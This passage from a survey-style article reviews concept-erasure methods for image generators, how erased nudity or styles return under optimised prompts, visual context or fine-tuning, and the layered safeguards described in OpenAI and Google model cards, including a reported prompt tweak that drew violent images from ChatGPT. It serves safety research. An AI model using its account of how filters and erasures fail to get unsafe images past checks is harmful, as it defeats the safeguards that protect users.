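*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also trains only the text encoder, and works with either cross-attention or joint attention. A language model generates pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, such as "a topless woman in garden" and "a woman in summer dress in garden". A small classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the two prompts apart from their token vectors. The encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator cannot tell apart, while a second loss keeps the vectors of the safe prompts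 close to their original values.

The method has a mathematical justification:

risk(unsafe prompts) ≤ risk(safe prompts) + gap

Risk is the chance that the picture contains the concept. The gap is the largest difference, over a family of classifiers, between the share of unsafe prompts a classifier flags and the share of safe prompts it flags. This gap bounds how much riskier unsafe prompts are than safe ones. If the best classifier flags 90% of unsafe prompts and 10% of safe ones, the gap is 0.80 and the bound is nearly useless. If it flags 52% and 48%, the gap is 0.04, so unsafe prompts are at most 4 percentage points riskier.

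The bound applies to prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. Adversarial prompts can fall outside that distribution, so only testing can show how well TEA resists them. Farashah and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA had the lowest rate of successful attacks among the methods they compared. Training takes seconds and doesn't slow generation.

### Removed or only disconnected

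HiRM and TEA, like Diff-QuickFix, leave the image network able to draw the concept. ESD, Forget-Me-Not and UCE change the image network itself, so it is less clear whether the network can still draw the concept afterwards.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, 2025) distinguish two ways a model might work after a concept is erased. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model can still draw the concept, but prompting with its name now produces something else. In *destruction-based removal*, the model is unlikely to draw the concept at all, whatever guides it. Both look the same on an ordinary prompt, because a diffusion model always produces some coherent picture.

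They erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and tested the models under increasingly difficult conditions. A classifier checked whether the pictures contained the erased concept. In the table, "hardest inputs" means text inputs optimised to bring the concept back, and "visual context" means that the model received partial visual evidence of the concept. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised concepts that nobody had erased. All figures are percentages:

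| Method | Ordinary prompts | Hardest inputs | Visual context | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested only on ordinary prompts. On the hardest inputs, the rate at which the classifier recognises these concepts rises to 71% for UCE, close to the roughly 78% for the unedited model. UCE therefore mostly disconnected the concepts from their usual words rather than removing them. ESD-u resists these inputs better than ESD-x, which fits the finding that layers outside cross-attention help to draw a car even when the prompt doesn't mention one.

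The resistant methods also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to be less likely to produce pictures of the concept, and the concept almost never returned. But the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52% of the trained model's pictures, so part of the method's apparent success may be general damage, as with SAeUron.

Lu and colleagues also compared what the models generated in place of the erased concept. As erasure became stronger, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent substitute, while ESD produced varied images. They interpret a consistent substitute as a sign of destruction and varied images as a sign of avoidance, but acknowledge that the division is not strict. STEREO, for instance, resists difficult text inputs much better than it resists visual context.

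### Retraining the path to the picture

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, try to remove the ability itself. They pair each picture that shows the concept with an edited copy that doesn't, for example by adding clothes to a nude figure. Then they add noise to the first picture and train the model to denoise it into the second. The target for the noise prediction is

ε_target = (z_t − α_t · z_ref) / σ_t

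where z_t is the noisy latent of the original picture, z_ref is the clean latent of the edited copy, and α_t and σ_t are the shares of picture and noise in the mixture. Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 in the original and 0.4 in the copy. With α_t = 0.8, σ_t = 0.6 and noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The target is (1.1 − 0.32) / 0.6 = 1.3. The model learns to treat part of the picture as noise, and removing that much noise leaves exactly 0.4.

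VisualErase trains this both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, so the model should avoid the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Another loss keeps the model's behaviour on the edited copies close to the original model's.

These are the percentages of pictures that a classifier recognised as Van Gogh's style, with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Most successful text-based test | Test without text |
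|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 76 | 96 | 76 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10 | 56 | 70 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 |
| MACE | 4 | 56 | 72 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With every earlier method in the study, the style could still be recovered without text in 46 to 74% of cases. Forget-Me-Not cut the link between the style and its name quite well but hardly affected the model's ability to paint the style. With VisualErase, the highest rate in any test was 0.1% for nudity and 8% for Taylor Swift's face.

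Part of the picture recovered without text may come from the test and not from the model, because the test has to give the model information about the concept in another form. Running the test on a style that the model never learned would show how large that part is. VisualErase may also damage other painters' styles, because its training pairs for Van Gogh turn paintings into realistic scenes. FID on COCO captions rose only from 14.0 to 14.7, but most of these captions describe everyday photographs, so this score would not reveal such damage.

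To erase a style or a face, VisualErase trains both cross-attention and self-attention layers. To erase nudity, it leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged and trains a tenth of the remaining weights. ESD likewise recommends training weights outside the cross-attention layers, which condition the image on the prompt, when the concept can appear without being named.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, see a different weakness in earlier methods, which often train on latents that the edited model would not produce itself. During generation, small errors push the model into territory where it had no training. OPSD-Erase lets the edited model generate from pure noise and corrects it on the latents it actually reaches. At each one, the next step for the unsafe prompt, c_unsafe, should match the step that the frozen original would take for a safe prompt, c_safe:

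step_edited(x, c_unsafe) ≈ step_original(x, c_safe)

For harmless prompts, the edited model has to match the original's step for the same prompt.

Like ESD, OPSD-Erase generates its training latents with the model being trained. It differs mainly in its target, which is the prediction for a specific safe picture rather than a reversed prediction. Its formulation uses only the direction of each step, not cross-attention, so it applies to both diffusion and flow-matching models. Zheng and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Z-Image, and report that it suppressed unsafe content more reliably than earlier methods, including on reworded prompts.

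From the start, they exclude the threat of someone who has the weights training them further, which they accept can in principle bring back any erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that most work on erasure has paid little attention to whether it lasts through later training. People often fine-tune open models for harmless reasons, such as teaching them a new style, so an erased concept might return by accident.

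### What a failed edit reveals about the model

Editing weights also tests how the model works. ESD lowers nudity on ordinary I2P prompts from 17.8% to 3.8%, so the weights it changed clearly mattered for those prompts. But nudity still appears in 79% of images from the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts, so the edited pathway was only one of several routes to nudity. A researcher who tested only the I2P prompts might have concluded that these weights contain the concept.

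A removed concept may return through the same layers that were edited. UCE changes how a cross-attention layer responds to particular text vectors, but a reworded prompt can send a vector through that layer that is different enough to avoid the edit. In the test without text, a style returned even though no words described it. The model must therefore store some of the information used to produce that style outside the connection between words and images.

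A failure may also occur because the edit weakened the only route without closing it. The gentle version of the two-dimensional edit left 55% of the erased concept in place, and a prompt that expresses the concept more strongly could make up for the loss. Switching off the edited layers for the prompts that still fail would help distinguish the two explanations. If the concept remained, it came by another route. If it disappeared and the rest of the picture survived, the weakened route was probably still carrying it.

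Combining edits gives some evidence for separate routes. On FLUX.1 [dev], Lee and colleagues combined HiRM, which changes the text encoder, with EraseAnything, which trains attention layers in the image network. These are the percentages of the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts that still produced nudity:

| Edit | Images with nudity |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4 |
| HiRM | 37.9 |
| EraseAnything | 29.5 |
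| Both | 3.2 |

HiRM alone leaves 43% of the original nudity rate, and EraseAnything alone leaves 33%. If the two edits worked independently, applying both would leave about 14% of the original rate, or nudity in 12.6% of images. The measured rate with both edits is only a quarter of that, so most prompts that still produce nudity after one edit are ones that the other can stop.

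## Safeguards of deployed image generators

Researchers tested nearly all of these edits and repairs on open models. Companies that sell access to their own generators publish much less about the underlying networks, but some describe their safeguards in the system cards or model cards released with a model.

### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, is the most detailed of these documents. Version 2.6 followed in November with a card of its own, as the company's *Deployment safety* index shows. The card for 2.5 covers two models, Sunburst and Flare, and describes checks at four points:

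1. Before training, classifiers help to remove explicit and other harmful material from the data.
2. When a request arrives, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, the image model never receives it.
3. A "safety reasoning model", which handles both text and pictures, then checks the prompt together with any picture the user has uploaded. A harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding edit can add up to a forbidden result.
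4. The same model examines the finished image and can withhold it from the user.

The last two checks also enforce a policy on biological risks. An image containing a correct diagram or written instructions could break that policy, and a detector trained to find nudity and blood would likely miss it.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. These are some of the results for Sunburst, in percent of prompts:

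| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual content | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 |

The system blocked about 170 prompts for every sexual image that got through, but fewer than four for every image of wrongdoing. Most research detectors target nudity and gore, and on this test they could improve only slightly on the system's handling of nudity. They could improve more on wrongdoing, but recognising it may depend more on what a scene means than on any one object in it.

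"Blocked" seems to cover both requests that the system refused before generation and finished images that the final check withheld. An early monitor could save computation only on the withheld images, because the refused requests never started generating.

The rates are also less precise than they look. Those for extremism are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, in which the older Images 2.0 produced one unsafe image and Sunburst produced none. A model with a true failure rate of 7% would still show no failures on 39 prompts about 6% of the time. Over all areas, 1.64% of prompts led to an unsafe image with Images 2.0, 1.41% with Flare and 1.09% with Sunburst, but OpenAI reports that none of the differences in this measure is statistically significant. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so unsafe images should be much rarer in ordinary use.

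The card gives no rate of wrongful refusals, which is a serious gap because a system that blocked every request would never show an unsafe image.

### Google's cards and an open checker

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers the model better known as Nano Banana Pro, and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) covers Nano Banana 2. Both list filtered training data, several kinds of safety training and "safety filtering" in the product, without specifying whether the filter examines the prompt, the picture or both. Google publishes picture-quality scores with margins of error, such as 1073 ± 5 for overall preference, but neither card gives rates of unsafe output or wrongful refusal.

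Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to generated images. The watermark helps people recognise that an image was generated, but it does not stop the model from producing unsafe images.

Safety filters appear to block some harmless requests. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, one user complained that the filter was blocking ordinary sleepwear, and another, who was building a virtual fitting room, described a similar problem. We can't estimate the rate of wrongful refusals from such complaints.

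Outside researchers have measured the other kind of error. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) reports safe rates of 52% for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter the prompt and draw something milder, while Seedream tended either to block the request or to let through a very toxic picture. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 1.09% because the prompts and judges were different.

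Developers of open models can supply an optional filter with the weights. *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from the research group CompVis, documents one such filter, a CLIP-based classifier that checks finished images for sexual and similar content. The card gives only "More information needed" for the model's description, developer and licence. This checker belongs to an early generation of open models, so it is a poor guide to what open-weight developers do now.

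OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 and Google's two cards do not mention monitoring attention or other internal signals.

### Pictures made token by token

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, unlike the company's earlier DALL·E, which is a diffusion model. The card for Images 2.5 does not describe the model's architecture, and Google's two cards refer readers to the cards of the underlying Gemini models. It is therefore unclear how far results from Stable Diffusion and FLUX apply to the most widely used products.

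An autoregressive generator chooses image tokens one after another, so the probability of a whole picture is a product:

p(x₁, …, x_N | c) = Π p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}, c)

Here c is the prompt, x_i is the i-th image token and N is the number of tokens. Each new token can still attend to the words of the prompt, so an attention map exists, but partway through the run the map covers only the part of the image the model has already generated.

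Suppose a model draws a picture as 1,024 tokens, in rows of 32 from top to bottom. A fifth of the way through, it has drawn about 205 tokens, a little over six rows. A monitor could examine the top of the picture in nearly final form, but any unsafe content that belongs in the middle would not have been drawn yet. At the same point, a diffusion model has a rough version of the whole picture, which detectors such as FlowGuard depend on.

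Diffusion and autoregressive models also differ in when randomness enters. Many diffusion samplers add no noise after the start, so the prompt and starting noise determine the image. A perfect forecast from the first step is therefore possible in principle, though it may be hard in practice. An autoregressive model usually samples each token at random. After 205 tokens it still has 819 random draws to make, and the signals recorded so far contain no information about how those draws will turn out.

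The limit on prompt filters therefore applies to these forecasts too. If 30% of the possible continuations are unsafe, any forecast made at that point will be wrong at least 30% of the time. The limit loosens as the model generates more of the image, but by then there is less computation left to save.

Some products also change the prompt before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and expand a basic prompt into a detailed plan. Attention maps for the words the user typed would miss whatever the model added, but the expanded prompt gives an ordinary text filter more text to check.

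Some methods developed on diffusion models can work on other kinds of generators. *Obliviate*, for example, found that negative guidance works on some autoregressive generators. Probes of the encoded prompt might transfer too, since a multimodal model also has to represent the request internally before it generates an image. Methods that decode a rough picture or compare denoising steps would need a different design.

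### Missed detection or permissive policy

An unsafe picture can reach a user because the safeguards failed to detect it, or because the company's rules allow it. Internal signals could help only in the first case. For example, even a perfect detector will not prevent sexualised edits of strangers' photographs if the service permits them.

A June 2026 case looks like missed detection. Mindgard, a British security start-up, slightly altered a popular prompt for humorous pictures, and ChatGPT responded with sexualised and graphically violent images. *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (B2B News, 2026) reports that the images appeared to break OpenAI's rules and that the company acted after hearing of the findings. *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, 2026) identifies the version as GPT-5.4.

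The prompt seemed harmless, which may explain why it passed the early checks, but not why the finished images passed theirs. If that last check ran as OpenAI describes, its classifier had access to everything the user would see. The classifier may have misjudged the images, or its threshold may have been too lenient. In either case, an internal monitor trained on the same labels might well have made the same mistake, and it would have had a blurrier picture to judge.

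OpenAI's own test measures missed detection directly, because it counts images that violate the company's policies and still pass every check. The T2ISafety results are harder to interpret because the benchmark applies its own standard, so at least part of Nano Banana Pro's 48% could come from pictures that Google permits. The six policy areas listed in Google's cards include hate speech and sexually explicit content but have no separate entry for graphic violence, one of the areas where the model did worst. Google's fuller policies may cover it.

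### What an internal monitor has to beat

The main alternative to an internal monitor is an image classifier that runs on the finished picture. It works with any generator and can be very cheap. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a text and image classifier that developers can use for free, up to a rate limit. To be worth adopting, an internal monitor would need comparable accuracy at a lower cost or with less delay.

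Comparing accuracy is difficult because companies seldom publish it. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, note that platforms have relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers to find new child sexual abuse material. They welcome OpenAI's (2026) model card, released in November with the company's own classifier, as a rare exception.

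Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test on pictures uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to about 38%. Developers of internal monitors would need to publish a similar comparison on generated pictures, with the number of unsafe images found held constant.

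The saving in computation is easier to estimate. If a full run takes G seconds and the monitor stops a share f of all runs after completing a fraction s of the work, the average saving per request is

saving = f · (1 − s) · G

The faster version of Images 2.6 can produce a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, according to OpenAI. If a monitor stopped 1% of such runs after a fifth of the work, it would save an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.048 seconds per request. If the operator also keeps the final check, the monitor reduces total computation only if it uses less than that per picture, which is under 1% of a run. UVR, the repair method for FLUX, needed about a tenth of a run even when it found nothing unsafe, although it was not designed solely as a detector.

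The monitor would save more time on a service that attracts many unsafe requests. If it stopped 20% of runs, it would save 0.96 seconds per request. But prompt filters would already have refused many of those requests, and the monitor saves time only on runs that have started.

Reducing delay is probably the stronger argument for internal monitoring. A final check makes every user wait after the picture is ready, whereas an internal monitor could run during the remaining generation steps. If the final check takes one second after a six-second run, dropping it would cut the wait from seven seconds to six. The operator would then have to rely on the internal monitor alone, and even FlowGuard missed many unsafe images from some generators.

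An operator could instead keep both the internal monitor and the final check, accepting the extra computation to improve accuracy. This would help only if the monitor caught unsafe images that the final check missed. With Sunburst, catching half of those missed images would lower the share of adversarial prompts that produce a visible unsafe image from 1.09% to about 0.55%. A company could test this by running the monitor on its own records of generations whose images wrongly passed the final check, and on a large sample of harmless ones to count false alarms.
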